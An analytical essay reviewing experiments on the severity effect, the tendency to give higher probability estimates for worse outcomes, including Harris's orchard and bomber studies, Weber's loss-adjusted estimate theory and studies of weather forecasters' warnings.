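# Why severe outcomes get higher stated probabilities: distorted belief or adjusted report

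## What the severity effect is and where in a judgment it could arise

The severity effect is the tendency to state a higher probability for a more severe event when the evidence about its likelihood is the same. Psychologists have found it in estimates made from pictures and in the numbers people attach to phrases such as "unlikely". Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, also found it in professionals. They gave weather forecasters in Southeast Asia the numerical chance of an impact such as flood damage, and the forecasters tended to choose a higher likelihood category for their warning when the impact was severe. The effect matters wherever people publish probabilities of disasters, including catastrophe from artificial intelligence, because a listener cannot tell from the figure alone how much of it reflects likelihood.

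In standard decision theory, a person estimates how probable each outcome is, judges separately how good or bad it would be (its utility), and multiplies the two. In the psychology doctoral thesis *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, Harris (2009) uses the example of an umbrella. Carrying it causes 10 units of annoyance whatever the weather, and getting wet causes 100. At a 30% chance of rain, going without it has an expected annoyance of 30, so it is better to carry the umbrella. At 8%, the expected annoyance is only 8, so it is better to leave it at home. But if dislike of getting wet raises the person's estimate from 8% to 13%, carrying the umbrella seems better again, and the unpleasantness of getting wet has been counted twice, once in the utility and once in the probability.

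### The orchard experiments

In 2009, Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn published *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, which reports a test designed to vary only the badness of the outcome. Harris gives the details in the thesis. People recruited online read about a farmer who had just bought an orchard, and saw a picture of it made up of 2,236 coloured cells, each standing for a tree. Grey trees bore good apples and yellow trees bore bad ones. One group read that the bad apples were sour and unfit to eat. The other read that they were fatally poisonous, and that the farmer's young daughter kept picking apples despite his warnings. Both groups then estimated the chance that the daughter would get a bad apple if she picked at random from any tree.

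Everyone saw the same three grids. Yellow cells made up less than 5% of the first, half of the second and more than 90% of the third. Counting the cells would have taken too long, so people had to estimate. Harris excluded anyone who took 15 minutes or more. People answered on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of five.

In the first study, the poison group gave higher estimates on all three grids. Harris then repeated the study unchanged with new participants. A third version used new colours and proportions and a revised text. The poison group's average was higher in all three studies, and the size of the gap did not depend reliably on which grid people saw in any of them.

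| Study | People analysed | Share of bad trees in the three grids | Partial eta squared | Average gap, poison minus sour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 (40 poison, 33 sour) | under 5%, 50%, over 90% | .09 | about 5 points |
| 2 | 100 (50 poison, 50 sour) | under 5%, 50%, over 90% | .04 | about 3 points |
| 3 | 227 (115 poison, 112 sour) | about 20%, 50%, 80% | .02 | about 3 points |

Partial eta squared here is the share of the variation in people's estimates that the cover story accounts for. The gaps in the last column are calculated from Harris's test statistics. The effect is small by both measures. Swapping a sour apple for one that would kill a child moved the average answer by about one step of the scale or less, and accounted for less than a tenth of the variation between people. The effect also halved in the exact repetition, as often happens when the first study of a small effect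 overestimates it, and Studies 2 and 3 only narrowly passed the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

In the first two studies, the cover stories differed in more than the poison, since only the severe version dwelt on the farmer's worry about his daughter. Study 3 corrected this. A contaminated pesticide caused the problem in both versions, whether sourness or poison, and the farmer worried in both. The effect appeared again but was smaller than in either earlier study. It is hard to say how much of the drop came from the better matching, because the effect had already fallen from .09 to .04 when the study was simply repeated.

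Still, it is a little surprising that an invented story produced any effect when people read and answered it in under three minutes. *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, a later paper that built on the orchard method, found the same effect with two new stories given to 389 Americans. In one, a run of sixes on a die either cost somebody $100 or cost nothing. In the other, a container falling from the air would either poison a city's water or slightly change its taste. Estimates were again higher for the bad outcomes, and the effect was about as large as in orchard Study 3.

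### Why comparing different events misleads

Severe events usually have a lower base rate than mild ones, meaning that they happen less often in general. People tend to overestimate rare events whether or not those events are bad. For example, on the orchard grid where fewer than 5% of the trees were bad, people who had read only about sour apples put the chance at 13% on average. Simply comparing people's answers about a dreadful event and a mild one would therefore mix the effect of severity with the effect of rarity.

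So a study that compares probability estimates for a severe event with its true frequency will probably find overestimation even if severity has no influence. Harris makes this objection to Thomas Wallsten's 1981 reanalysis of X-ray diagnoses. The diagnosticians overestimated the probability that a lesion was a malignant tumour, but malignant tumours were rare as well as severe, so the overestimation may not be a severity effect. The same objection applies to weather forecasters' overestimates of severe weather. News coverage is another confound, since fires and accidents get a lot of it and come easily to mind.

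With verbal phrases, the confound works in the opposite direction. Using forecasts with words such as "possible" and "likely", Wallsten, Samuel Fillenbaum and James Cox showed in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* that people interpret a probability word partly according to how common the event is. "Likely" rain suggests a higher number in London than in Cairo. In *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, Weber (1994) summarises the finding by saying that the number a person reads into a phrase is a weighted average of what the word suggests on its own and the event's base rate.

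This can hide a severity effect completely. Suppose, with invented figures, that "slight chance" on its own suggests 10%, and that a reader gives the phrase and the base rate equal weight. If she thinks 20% of people get gastric trouble in a year and 2% get skin cancer, she will read "slight chance" as 15% for gastric trouble and 6% for skin cancer. If severity then added three points, the cancer figure would be 9%. A researcher who compared 15% with 9% would conclude that severity lowers probabilities.

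Elke Weber and Denis Hilton encountered this problem in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990). Their participants imagined a doctor telling them they had, for example, a slight chance of developing a condition, and wrote down the probability they thought the doctor had in mind. Most people gave a higher number for gastric disturbances than for skin cancer. Among those who believed their own risks of the two were equal, the number was higher for skin cancer. Weber took this as evidence that severity raises the number once base rates are controlled for.

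Other readings of the same experiments find a less consistent effect. Patt and Schrag, in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, report that when Weber and Hilton told participants that the conditions were equally common, the numbers they gave rose with severity at first, then fell as the conditions became life-threatening. Harris found a reliable upward effect in only four of the scenarios, which Weber and Hilton had borrowed from Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox. Those four include a wart that might grow back and a flu shot with life-threatening side effects. It is hard to make such scenarios comparable in everything but severity with a statistical correction.

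Telling people the base rate can make a severity effect harder to detect. In a 1996 experiment, Fischer and Jungermann told participants that drugs of a certain type usually caused headaches in 10 cases out of 1,000, then asked what a leaflet meant by saying that one such drug "rarely" caused them. Severity had no effect on the answers. Harris points out that this is unsurprising, because the question more or less contained the answer.

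Patt and Schrag tested 152 science students in Boston. Some played a television forecaster and chose words to describe a 10% chance. They picked stronger words for a hurricane hitting the city than for early snow flurries. The rest played viewers and gave a probability range for an event the forecaster called "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". The viewers' most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the flurries, the reverse of a severity effect. Patt and Schrag argue that audiences expect exaggeration about disasters and discount it. They may be right, but a student could also reasonably think that devastating hurricanes reach Boston less often than cold snaps, and the results fit both explanations.

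In 2011, Harris and Corner controlled for base rates by describing a single event and varying only its consequences. The event was a rise in sea level around an island, again described as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". In one version the rise would make the island disappear, and in the other high cliffs protected it. According to Liefgreen and colleagues, people took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the island would disappear. The sea rises just as often in both versions, so base rates cannot explain the difference. The orchard scenario uses the same design, since the picture fixes the probability and the cover story changes only the consequences.

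Researchers still compare different events when studying the severity effect. Clelland and Haigh (2024), in *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola*, report two experiments with a total of 1,318 people, who judged severe outcomes more likely than mild ones when both came with a stated ratio such as 1 in 100. Their example of the effect compares Ebola with Lyme disease. Background knowledge affects such judgments even when the ratio is stated. In an experiment that Patt and Schrag describe, people learned that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. They used more confident words for the risk if the destination was Calcutta than if it was Honolulu.

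That kind of influence would lower estimates for a rare disease, so Clelland and Haigh's result may hold in spite of it. Liefgreen and colleagues describe a possible opposite effect. A 40% chance can seem high for something that normally happens 20% of the time and low for something that normally happens 60% of the time. If people judge by that contrast, rarity alone will make a severe event seem more likely. With the orchard and island designs, researchers don't have to guess which of these tendencies is stronger.

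### The effect is silent on accuracy

A severity effect is a difference between the probability estimates of two groups, or between two estimates from one person. It does not show which estimate is nearer the truth. Researchers define it this way because people misjudge probabilities for many reasons unrelated to how bad the outcome is. For example, *Unrealistic comparative optimism* mentions that black squares may catch the eye more than white ones. Comparing two groups who look at the same squares cancels out this source of error.

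In the orchard, which group was more accurate depended on the share of bad trees. When few trees were bad, both groups guessed too high, and the poison group was further off. When half were bad, the sour group was nearly right and the poison group guessed too high. When almost all were bad, the poison group's higher estimate was closer to the true share.

*Unrealistic comparative optimism* also reports a study of 200 people that used a game with real money. A player drew a counter from a bag of six four times, putting it back after each draw. One counter was red. Some participants heard that drawing it even once would cost the player £5, and the others heard of no penalty. The first group put the chance of drawing red at least once at 45.7% on average, and the second at 37.2%. The true chance is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%, so the first group's average was more accurate. The result is fragile,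 since a repetition with clearer instructions found no overall effect of severity. But it shows that correcting for a severity effect by lowering the higher estimate can make that estimate worse.

### Three stages of a judgment

Harris divides probability estimation into three stages. A person first gathers and selects evidence. She then uses it to form an internal estimate, the probability she privately arrives at. Finally, she states a probability as a number, a word or a category, and experimenters see only this report.

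Suppose two people advise the farmer, and both look at a grid in which half the trees are yellow. The first privately thinks the chance is 50% but says 55% to be on the safe side. This is response bias, a change in the report but not in the internal estimate. The second says 55% because knowing the apples are deadly has made them believe the chance is that high. This is belief distortion, a change in the internal estimate caused by how bad the outcome is. The farmer hears the same number from both. The advisers would behave differently only if something made them act on their private estimates, such as a bet with their own money.

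An older experiment on good outcomes shows how a report can differ from the belief behind it. People guess whether they will draw a marked card from a pack, and they say yes more often when the marked card wins something. Paul Windschitl and colleagues, whose work Harris reviews, argue that people knowingly make a hopeful guess while their private estimate of the odds stays realistic, so this is not wishful thinking.

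Harris rules out the first stage, evidence, as the source of the orchard results. The whole grid stayed in view while people answered, so nobody had to search for evidence. If the thought of poison had only made people more careful, their answers should have become more accurate, but on two of the three grids they became less accurate. Knowledge of real orchards can't explain the gap either, because sour apples are far more common than poisoned ones, so such knowledge would have lowered the poison estimates.

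Even when the whole grid is in view, people may not look at it evenly. Someone who has just read about a poisoned child may keep looking back at the yellow trees. Maya Bar-Hillel, David Budescu and Moty Amar traced apparent wishful thinking about football World Cups to a roughly similar shift of attention. Harris did not record where participants looked, so uneven attention remains a possible explanation. If participants did look more at the yellow trees, the result would still count as belief distortion, because they would sincerely believe the higher figure, but the cause would be the information they took in.

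Phrases are harder to place in this scheme than grids, because the person answering has to work out what somebody else meant. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert showed in 2006 how tact affects that interpretation. A doctor may say "possibly" to soften a grave diagnosis, and a patient who recognises the softening will read the word as a higher probability than it would normally carry. The patient's stated probability then rises with the severity of the illness, even though neither person has a distorted belief. Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024), in *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, note that severity raises likelihoods both when people translate words into numbers and when they translate numbers into words. Either result could come from people's sense of how others talk about bad news.

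Three accounts might explain the severity effect. The first, which Weber set out, is that people shift their estimate towards the less harmful kind of error, and when an event is severe, guessing too low usually does more harm than guessing too high. The second is that people mistake their agitation at a frightening prospect for a sign that it is likely. The third is bracing, in which people lower their expectations shortly before news arrives so that bad news will hurt less. Harris favours the first because, in further experiments, the effect depended on whether anyone could still act on the estimate. However, he found it hard to establish whether people adjust their internal estimate or their report.

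## Estimates adjusted for the cost of guessing too low

Weber wrote her 1994 article to explain more than the severity effect. It also covers used-car prices and choices between lotteries, and its general claim is that people who estimate an uncertain quantity take account of what will happen if they get it wrong. Applied to probabilities, the argument has four steps:

1. The person is unsure of the probability. A patient whose doctor mentions a "slight chance" of skin cancer might think this means 3%, or 10%.
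2. One error costs more than the other, which is called an asymmetric loss. A patient who takes the chance to be lower than it is may skip check-ups and die as a result. If she takes it to be higher than it is, she has a few unnecessary check-ups and then feels relieved.
3. Something depends on the estimate. The patient uses it to decide how often to see a doctor.
4. She therefore leans towards the cheaper error and settles on a higher figure than she otherwise would. The result is a loss-adjusted estimate.

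Weber names two conditions for the effect, uncertainty and unequal consequences for guessing too high or too low. She leaves implicit a third, that somebody will act on the estimate, perhaps because an error usually does harm only if somebody does. Harris made that condition explicit, and his experiments depend on it.

To explain how people might come to give higher estimates, Weber borrows from a model by Einhorn and Hogarth. She proposes that people start from their best guess and then imagine other values the probability might have. When the outcome is very bad, they imagine more values above the guess than below it, which raises their final estimate. She attributes this to fear of the consequences of guessing too low, so her account leaves some room for emotion.

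Some of Weber's best evidence comes from prices. In 1979, Birnbaum and Stegner gave people several estimates of a used car's value and asked them for its true value. People advising the buyer, who loses money if the estimate is too high, gave more weight to the low estimates, while those advising the seller gave more weight to the high ones. Weber illustrates this with an old Volvo that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. Someone who trusts the mechanic more might value it at $2,150. With a moderate adjustment for the costs of error, a buyer would say $2,025 and a seller $2,275.

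She had less evidence for probabilities, mostly from studies of phrases such as "slight chance", and she acknowledges that Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu found little distortion when people judged probabilities directly. Before the orchard experiments, it was unclear whether the argument applied to direct probability judgments.

### How far to lean

Weber gives no formula for how far a probability should move, but a simple one follows if the cost of an error is proportional to its size. Let c_under be the cost of each percentage point by which an answer is too low, and c_over the cost of each point by which it is too high. Let F(r) be the chance, in the person's opinion, that the true figure is below r.

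Suppose she is about to answer r and wonders whether to go one point higher. If the true figure is above r, which she thinks has a chance of 1 − F(r), the extra point saves her c_under. If it is below r, the extra point costs her c_over. Going higher is worthwhile as long as c_under × (1 − F(r)) is greater than c_over × F(r). She should stop where the two are equal, which is where

F(r) = c_under / (c_under + c_over)

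The best answer is therefore a quantile of her probability distribution. If the two errors are equally bad, it is the median, the figure she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. If guessing too low is nine times as bad as guessing too high, the formula gives 9/10, so she should choose the figure she thinks has a 90% chance of being too high.

In the orchard, the true figure is the share of bad trees. The true figure is harder to define for an event that can happen only once. One option is the probability that someone with all the available evidence would give.

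Suppose two people both think the probability is 10% on average. The first is very unsure, and her uncertainty follows a Beta(1,9) distribution, for which F(r) = 1 − (1 − r)⁹. If guessing too low and guessing too high are equally bad, she should answer 1 − 0.5^(1/9), or about 7%. If guessing too low is nine times as bad, she should answer 1 − 0.1^(1/9), or about 23%. The second person's uncertainty follows Beta(100,900), which is much narrower. She is about as confident as someone who has seen the event happen in 100 of 1,000 similar cases.

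| Cost of guessing too low, relative to too high | Quantile | Best answer if very unsure, Beta(1,9) | Best answer if fairly sure, Beta(100,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one ninth | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| equal | 50% | 7% | 10% |
| 9 times | 90% | 23% | 11% |
| 99 times | 99% | 40% | 12% |

When guessing too low is as bad as guessing too high, the unsure person's best answer is below 10%. She thinks the probability is most likely small but could be large, which pulls the average above the median.

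The same rule can be used to estimate how large the orchard effect should have been. In the first two orchard studies, the answers of people who saw the same grid and read the same story had a standard deviation of about ten points, calculated from Harris's statistics. If each person's own uncertainty followed a bell curve with about the same standard deviation, a nine-to-one cost ratio should have raised the poison estimates by about 13 points. They rose by only three to five points, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6 to 2.2. Probably no one thinks a child's death is only twice as bad as a needless worry about apples. So if people were adjusting for cost, they either adjusted much less than they should have under the rule or felt much surer of their estimates than they should have.

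### What the account predicts

The table predicts that the severity effect should be larger when people are less sure of the probability, and that it should reverse when false alarms are worse than missed dangers. Harris suggests a way to test the reversal. In his example, the bad apples would cause only a day of stomach cramps, but keeping the daughter out of the orchard would require moving to a farm 50 miles away and changing her school. Overestimating would then be the worse error, so people should give lower figures. (His text accidentally swaps "overestimate" and "underestimate" here, but the example makes the meaning clear.) The used-car experiment found a similar reversal between buyers and sellers, though in prices rather than probabilities.

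If people adjust their estimates this way, the effect should also disappear when nobody can act on the estimate. Guessing too high or too low then has no consequences, so no figure is better than another under the rule. People who still want to be accurate have no reason to prefer one error over the other, so they should answer as they would for a harmless event.

This last prediction fits Harris's account better than Weber's. Weber also counts psychological costs, such as disappointment when a result is worse than expected, which people can feel even if they could have done nothing about it. If such costs matter, some severity effect could remain even when people have no control. Harris counts only costs that arise through somebody's decision, which makes his version narrower but easier to test.

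Weber and Harris also disagree about good outcomes. Weber thinks that very good outcomes should also get higher probabilities, because people who underestimate the chance of one may fail to pursue it, which is costly too. Harris says that this isn't a loss, since a good outcome that fails to happen has no negative consequences. Four of his experiments with good outcomes, including one in which participants could win a Mars bar, found no effect, which fits his version better than hers. But ordinary decision theory counts a missed opportunity as a cost, so his version avoids predicting an effect for good outcomes partly by defining costs narrowly.

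### The bomber experiments

After the three orchard studies, Harris ran Study 4 to see whether the severity effect would appear in a different story, not to study control. Participants read about a British bomber that was running out of fuel and had to drop its bomb somewhere inside a circle on a map. A river crossed the circle, and the bomb would explode only if it hit land. In the severe version, the land was a crowded city and the explosion would kill all the inhabitants, while in the mild version it was empty fields. Participants estimated the chance of the bomb hitting land on three maps with rivers of different widths.

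Severity had no apparent effect. Study 5 repeated the experiment with a grid over the map, in case the separate cells of the orchard picture had made the difference. Severity again had no reliable influence.

Harris noticed that the farmer in the orchard story could still act, for example by keeping his daughter away from the trees, whereas the bomb in the bomber story would land inside the circle whatever anyone estimated. If people adjust their estimates for the harm an error would cause, this difference could explain why the severity effect appeared in the orchard story but not in the bomber story.

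However, the bomber results are weaker evidence of no effect than they seem. Study 4 excluded 39 of its 100 participants. Given the spread of the answers, it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of three points, which is roughly what the second and third orchard studies found. Study 5 was larger, but its chance was still only about two in five. Both studies could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

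According to a note in the thesis, *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) reports the orchard studies and the two experiments that followed the bomber studies, but not Studies 4 and 5. The paper therefore omits both the results that first suggested the importance of control and the fact that the severity effect twice failed to appear in a new story.

### Varying control directly

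The orchard and bomber stories differ in many ways besides control, so in Studies 6 and 7 Harris kept the story the same and changed only what the people in it could do.

Study 6 used the orchard scenario again, and all participants read about poisonous apples. In one version, the farmer had tried everything to keep his "free-spirited" daughter out, and no feasible steps remained. In the other, he had asked the participant for an estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence. The fence carried a small risk of hurting the daughter, so guessing too high also had a downside, though a much smaller one than guessing too low.

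Estimates were about three points higher when the farmer could still put up the fence. This gap appeared on the grids where few or half of the trees were bad, but not on the grid where almost all were. When the farmer could do nothing, estimates for poisonous apples were statistically indistinguishable from the estimates for sour apples in the first two orchard studies. This is the most direct support for Harris's account, because taking away control seems to have removed the whole severity effect. However, the comparison is between participants in different studies, who were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

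Study 7 varied both severity and control in a new story. The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted a site for training pilots, and debris from its planes might fall on the land below. The land was either a crowded town, where debris would kill anyone beneath it, or a wasteland, where it would only make litter. In the version with control, the site was the RAF's current favourite, and the RAF asked the participant for an estimate. In the version without control, no other airspace was available and the training had to go ahead. If Harris is right, estimates should be higher for the town than for the wasteland, but only when the RAF still has a choice.

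| Study | Took part | Analysed | Comparison | Size of average gap | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 61 | city or fields, too late to act | under 1 point | 0.07 |
| 5 | 165 | 110 | city or fields, too late to act | about 1 point | 0.48 |
| 6 | 247 | 192 | poison, with or without a possible fence | about 3 points | 6.27 |
| 7 | 266 | 205 | town or wasteland, site still open | probably about 4 points | 2.51 (see below) |
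| 7 | as above | as above | town or wasteland, site fixed | about 1 point | 0.27 |

F is a test statistic that rises as the difference between groups grows relative to the spread of answers within them. With samples of this size, an F of about 3.9 or more counts as significant. The gaps are calculated from Harris's statistics, and those for Study 7 assume four groups of equal size.

For the crucial comparison in Study 7, Harris reports an F of 2.51 and a p-value below .05, but an F of 2.51 with this many people gives a p-value of about .11. The study's other results suggest that the F is a mistake. If the four groups were about equal in size, those results imply an F of about 5.7 and a p-value of about .02. The 2.51 may be a t statistic. In a comparison of two groups, F is the square of t, and 2.51 squared is 6.3.

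### How strong the evidence for control is

Even with that number corrected, Study 7 is inconclusive. Severity had a significant effect with control and no significant effect without it, but the difference between the two effects might be due to chance. The interaction, which tests that difference, was not significant.

Harris also tests whether the means fit his predicted pattern, in which one group is higher than the other three. The result was convincing (F = 10.17), but this test can also give a significant result when there is no interaction. Suppose the town added a fixed amount to everyone's estimate, and a choice of site separately added another fixed amount. Severity would then matter equally with and without control, which contradicts the account. Yet with the overall differences Harris reports for severity and control, the pattern test would still have given a significant F of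 about 5.8.

In both studies, participants in the versions with control also read that somebody in the story wanted their estimate to help make a decision, while those in the versions without control did not. Harris acknowledges this difference and treats it as part of the manipulation, since it gives participants a sense that their answer matters. But people may be more cautious when someone asks them for advice. In the original orchard story the farmer asked for the estimate, while in the bomber story nobody did. A request for advice could therefore account for the results of the seven studies about as well as somebody's ability to act. An experimenter could separate the two by having the farmer explain that he can do nothing and then ask for an estimate out of curiosity.

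Another concern is that Harris excluded between 22% and 39% of participants in Studies 4 to 7. Harris removed minors, repeat entries, people who gave an age of 90 or over, anyone who took too long, and anyone who put the three pictures in the wrong order. These rules were sensible and the same in every study, but the story a person had just read may have affected whether they ordered the pictures correctly. If the rules removed more careless people from one group than from the other, they could have created or hidden a gap of a few points.

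Harris also uses control to explain why severity had a reliable upward effect in only four of Weber and Hilton's medical scenarios. He argues that only these four involved a decision, such as whether to have the flu shot. In the others, a doctor at an annual check-up told the patient that she might develop a condition such as an ulcer, and Harris thinks that no decision follows from this. But Weber's explanation of the skin cancer result relies on a decision about medical monitoring, and someone who might get an ulcer seems to face the same decision. If two researchers can disagree about whether the same kind of scenario involves control, it is too easy to explain results by deciding afterwards which scenarios involved it.

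### Later studies

The container and dice stories in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* make the same problem worse. The container that may poison a city's water is very similar to the bomber's bomb, and the text mentions nothing anyone could do. Yet severity raised estimates across the two stories combined (F = 9.87), and its effect did not differ reliably between them. A reader of the container story might imagine the authorities warning people not to drink the water, but a reader of the bomber story might equally imagine an evacuation.

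The game with the £5 penalty is harder still to reconcile with Harris's account. The penalty raised participants' estimates even though they had no choice to make that depended on them. In the repetition, the penalty had no overall effect, but among those who heard about it, people who were about to play gave higher estimates than people who were judging somebody else's chances. The practical costs that Harris has in mind could not explain this, but Weber's psychological costs could, since losing £5 is more disappointing to someone who expected to keep it.

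A business forecasting experiment gives better support for the basic idea. Harris cites a 2005 study by Lawrence and O'Connor that varied the costs of different errors and found that people's forecasts changed to match. Because it varied the costs themselves, it tests the theory more directly than the orchard does. However, the participants were forecasting business data, not the chance of a terrible event.

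Liefgreen and colleagues used the theory to predict that weather forecasters would choose a higher likelihood category when the impact would be severe, because too weak a flood warning may leave a town unprepared. Across two studies, 363 forecasters and scientists chose warnings on a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The effect appeared overall but varied by country. In the first study, it was present in the Philippines and absent in Indonesia. In the second, it was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not significant in Malaysia or the Philippines. When the researchers used the forecasters' own judgments of severity instead of the severity intended in the scenario, they found the expected relationship in every country.

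The study didn't vary how bad a false alarm would be or what people could do about the weather, so it supports the severity effect more than it supports this explanation for it. It also creates a difficulty for the first step of Weber's argument, because the scenario gave the forecasters the likelihood of the impact as a number. Someone told that the chance is 40% has little to be unsure about except which category fits it. Clelland and Haigh found a severity effect with stated ratios, which raises the same difficulty. If the consequences of error influence these answers, they may do so when people choose how to express a probability rather than when they estimate it.

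None of Harris's seven studies varied how sure people were, though doing so would be a simple test of this explanation. An experimenter could show some people a grid of 2,000 trees for a few seconds and let others count a grid of 20. If the explanation is right, the severity effect should be much smaller for those who can count. The evidence that the consequences of guessing too low influence estimates in general is stronger than the evidence that they explain the severity effect.

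### Does an adjusted probability count severity twice?

Harris calls the adjustment a rational response to uncertainty. One objection is that whoever uses the raised probability may then weigh it by the harm, which would count the harm twice, as in the umbrella example.

Suppose a harm would cost 100 units and a precaution costing 15 would prevent it. An adviser thinks the probability of the harm is 10% on average, with the wide uncertainty of Beta(1,9). The expected harm is 10, so the precaution isn't worth buying. But if the adviser follows the quantile rule with a nine-to-one cost ratio, she reports 23%. Her listener calculates an expected harm of 23 and buys the precaution, losing 5 units on average.

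Her uncertainty about the probability doesn't justify the higher figure here. The true probability may be 2% or 30%, but averaged over all the values she considers possible, the chance of harm is still 10%, and a listener making a single yes-or-no decision needs only that average.

The quantile rule gives a different answer because it applies when the figure is used directly as the plan. Suppose a hospital is preparing beds for the share of a town that will catch a disease. It expects 10%, with the same wide uncertainty, and each missing bed is nine times as bad as each empty one. It should then prepare for 23%. Severity is counted only once, because nobody multiplies the 23% by anything afterwards.

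Harris replies that the adjustment responds to "the uncertainty of the uncertainty". People's estimates are unreliable, so it makes sense to keep a margin on the side where a mistake would do most harm, and the margin should shrink as they become more confident. This is reasonable if the margin corrects a tendency to guess too low, but people tend to guess too high for rare events. On the orchard grid with the fewest bad trees, even the sour group guessed too high, and the margin made a poorly calibrated estimate worse.

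Harris accepts that counting severity twice, in the estimate and again in the decision, would be irrational, and he suggests an experiment to test whether people do it. Participants would estimate the chance of a poisoned apple and decide on the same page whether to put up the fence. If they avoid double-counting, their estimates should be no higher for poisoned apples than for sour ones, because they can take severity into account in the decision. But Harris notes that DeKay, Patiño-Echeverri and Fischbeck found that people who preferred a precaution tended to want it whatever the probability. Such people would have no reason to lower their estimates, so a high estimate would not prove that they had counted severity twice.

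The forecasters' grid shows how double-counting could happen in practice. The colour of a warning, from green to red, depends on both likelihood and severity. Forecasters who had already marked an impact as severe did not need to raise its likelihood as well, but many did. Liefgreen and colleagues suggest they did so because the public may not realise how bad the impact would be, and a higher likelihood makes people more likely to act as the forecaster thinks they should. This could justify the higher likelihood if the public does underestimate the harm, but an emergency planner who weighs the harm correctly will overreact to the same warning.

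Weber suggests that people list the hidden rewards and punishments for guessing too high and for guessing too low, and then decide which of them should count. Following this advice, the adviser in the example could say that the probability is 10% on average, with one chance in ten that it is above 23%. The hospital could then plan for 23%, and the person considering the precaution could use the 10%.

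## Whether the adjustment changes the belief or only the report

An adviser who estimates a 10% chance but is very unsure of it might follow the quantile rule and answer 23%. She may believe that figure, or she may still privately think 10%. So evidence that people respond to the consequences of error does not show whether those consequences changed their belief or only what they said.

Whether people know that they are adjusting is a separate question. A forecaster might change her report without realizing it, if she chooses "medium" because "low" sounds wrong for a deadly flood and doesn't notice that the number supports only "low". People usually know when they are shading an answer, so if they are unaware of an adjustment, it is more likely that their belief has changed, but not certain.

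### Evidence for a changed belief

Weber proposes that fear makes people imagine more values above their first guess than below it. This would change the belief, because it happens while they are still forming the estimate, so they have no lower figure that they privately believe.

Weber supports the idea with perception experiments in which people say whether they detected a faint signal. When experimenters change the rewards for right and wrong answers, people change how readily they report a signal, with little apparent effort and perhaps without awareness. But the usual explanation is that the rewards change how strong an impression a person needs before saying yes, not the impression itself. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people can adjust their answers unknowingly than that they change their beliefs.

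Harris also leans towards the view that the belief itself changes. The participants who contacted him afterwards asked only how accurate they had been, which suggests that they had been trying to be accurate. He thinks it would make little sense for people to deliberately inflate their own risk of disease in a fictitious doctor's report. And the equations that best describe how people value used cars for buyers and sellers seem to him too complicated for people to apply consciously.

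These arguments are weak. People who write to an experimenter may care more about accuracy than those who don't. In the car experiments, someone can follow a simple policy, such as giving low values when advising a buyer, without knowing the equation that a psychologist later fits to her answers. In a later version, Birnbaum and colleagues asked for the highest price a buyer should pay. That question encourages caution, so a low answer need not reflect a low opinion of the car.

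Harris's best evidence is Bottom and Paese's 1999 bargaining experiment. Pairs of participants negotiated over a used truck. The buyer's limit was $15,500 and the seller's was $13,500, and neither knew the other's. During the negotiation, they wrote down estimates of the other side's limit on a form that the other side never saw. They tended to overestimate how much their opponent could concede.

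Harris attributes this optimism to the unequal consequences of the two errors, since a negotiator who underestimates how far the other side can move may settle for a bad deal. The opponent would not read the estimates, so nobody had a reason to shade them. When the two sides revealed their limits at the end, some of the optimists still believed their own estimates and concluded that their opponents were lying. They would hardly have reacted this way if they had never believed the figures they wrote down.

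In both of Bottom and Paese's studies, optimistic negotiators also made more profitable deals, and they were no more likely to end without one. But this doesn't show that they became optimistic because it helped them, since they may simply have hoped for a good deal.

Later evidence also points the other way. *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* reports three studies in which negotiators consistently underestimated the room for agreement, and it attributes the error to what they learn from bargaining. Suppose a buyer thinks the truck's seller won't go below $14,500. She bargains accordingly, pays about that much and never discovers that she could have paid less. A buyer who thinks the seller will go down to $12,000 meets firm refusals and has to revise her estimate. Bargaining therefore corrects only the buyers who are too optimistic, which would bias estimates even if the costs of error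 had no effect. Bottom and Paese's experiment is good evidence that a private estimate can be biased, but weaker evidence that the costs of error cause the bias. It also concerned prices, not the probability of a severe outcome.

### Evidence for a changed report

The study of Southeast Asian weather forecasters seems to support the view that the adjustment changes only the report, because the forecasters didn't have to estimate the likelihood. They could also mark severity separately on the warning grid, whereas an adviser to the farmer in the orchard story could urge caution only by giving a higher figure. The researchers found that getting a more alarming warning colour was not the main reason forecasters raised the likelihood.

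In the main study, 213 forecasters and scientists first issued warnings. The researchers then showed them a warning for a minor impact with a low likelihood and asked how they would mark a severe impact with the same likelihood. Participants could raise only the severity, or raise the likelihood as well.

| Country | Effect of severity on likelihood category (t) | Rated severe impacts as likelier overall | Endorsed raising the likelihood |
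|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 4.3 | 61% | 19% |
| Malaysia | 0.9 | 52% | 17% |
| Philippines | 0.9 | 47% | 19% |
| Vietnam | 10.2 | 79% | 32% |

A t above about 2 is statistically significant. The percentages in the middle column are weaker evidence than they look, because random variation would put nearly half of the forecasters in that column even if severity had no influence.

The researchers suggest that the effect may have been absent in Malaysia and the Philippines because forecasters there took the survey in English, not their first language. But Filipino forecasters in the pilot study also used English and did show the effect, while Indonesians using a translation did not. Another possibility is that the recruitment email for the main study in the Philippines accidentally included the research questions, which may have made forecasters there more careful to keep likelihood and severity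 apart.

Few forecasters endorsed raising the likelihood, and their descriptions of what they would usually do were almost uncorrelated with what they had done (0.03). This suggests that most of them were not following a deliberate policy, though some may have been reluctant to admit to exaggerating. The behavioural scores were also noisy, which would weaken any correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that they had not designed the questions to test self-knowledge well.

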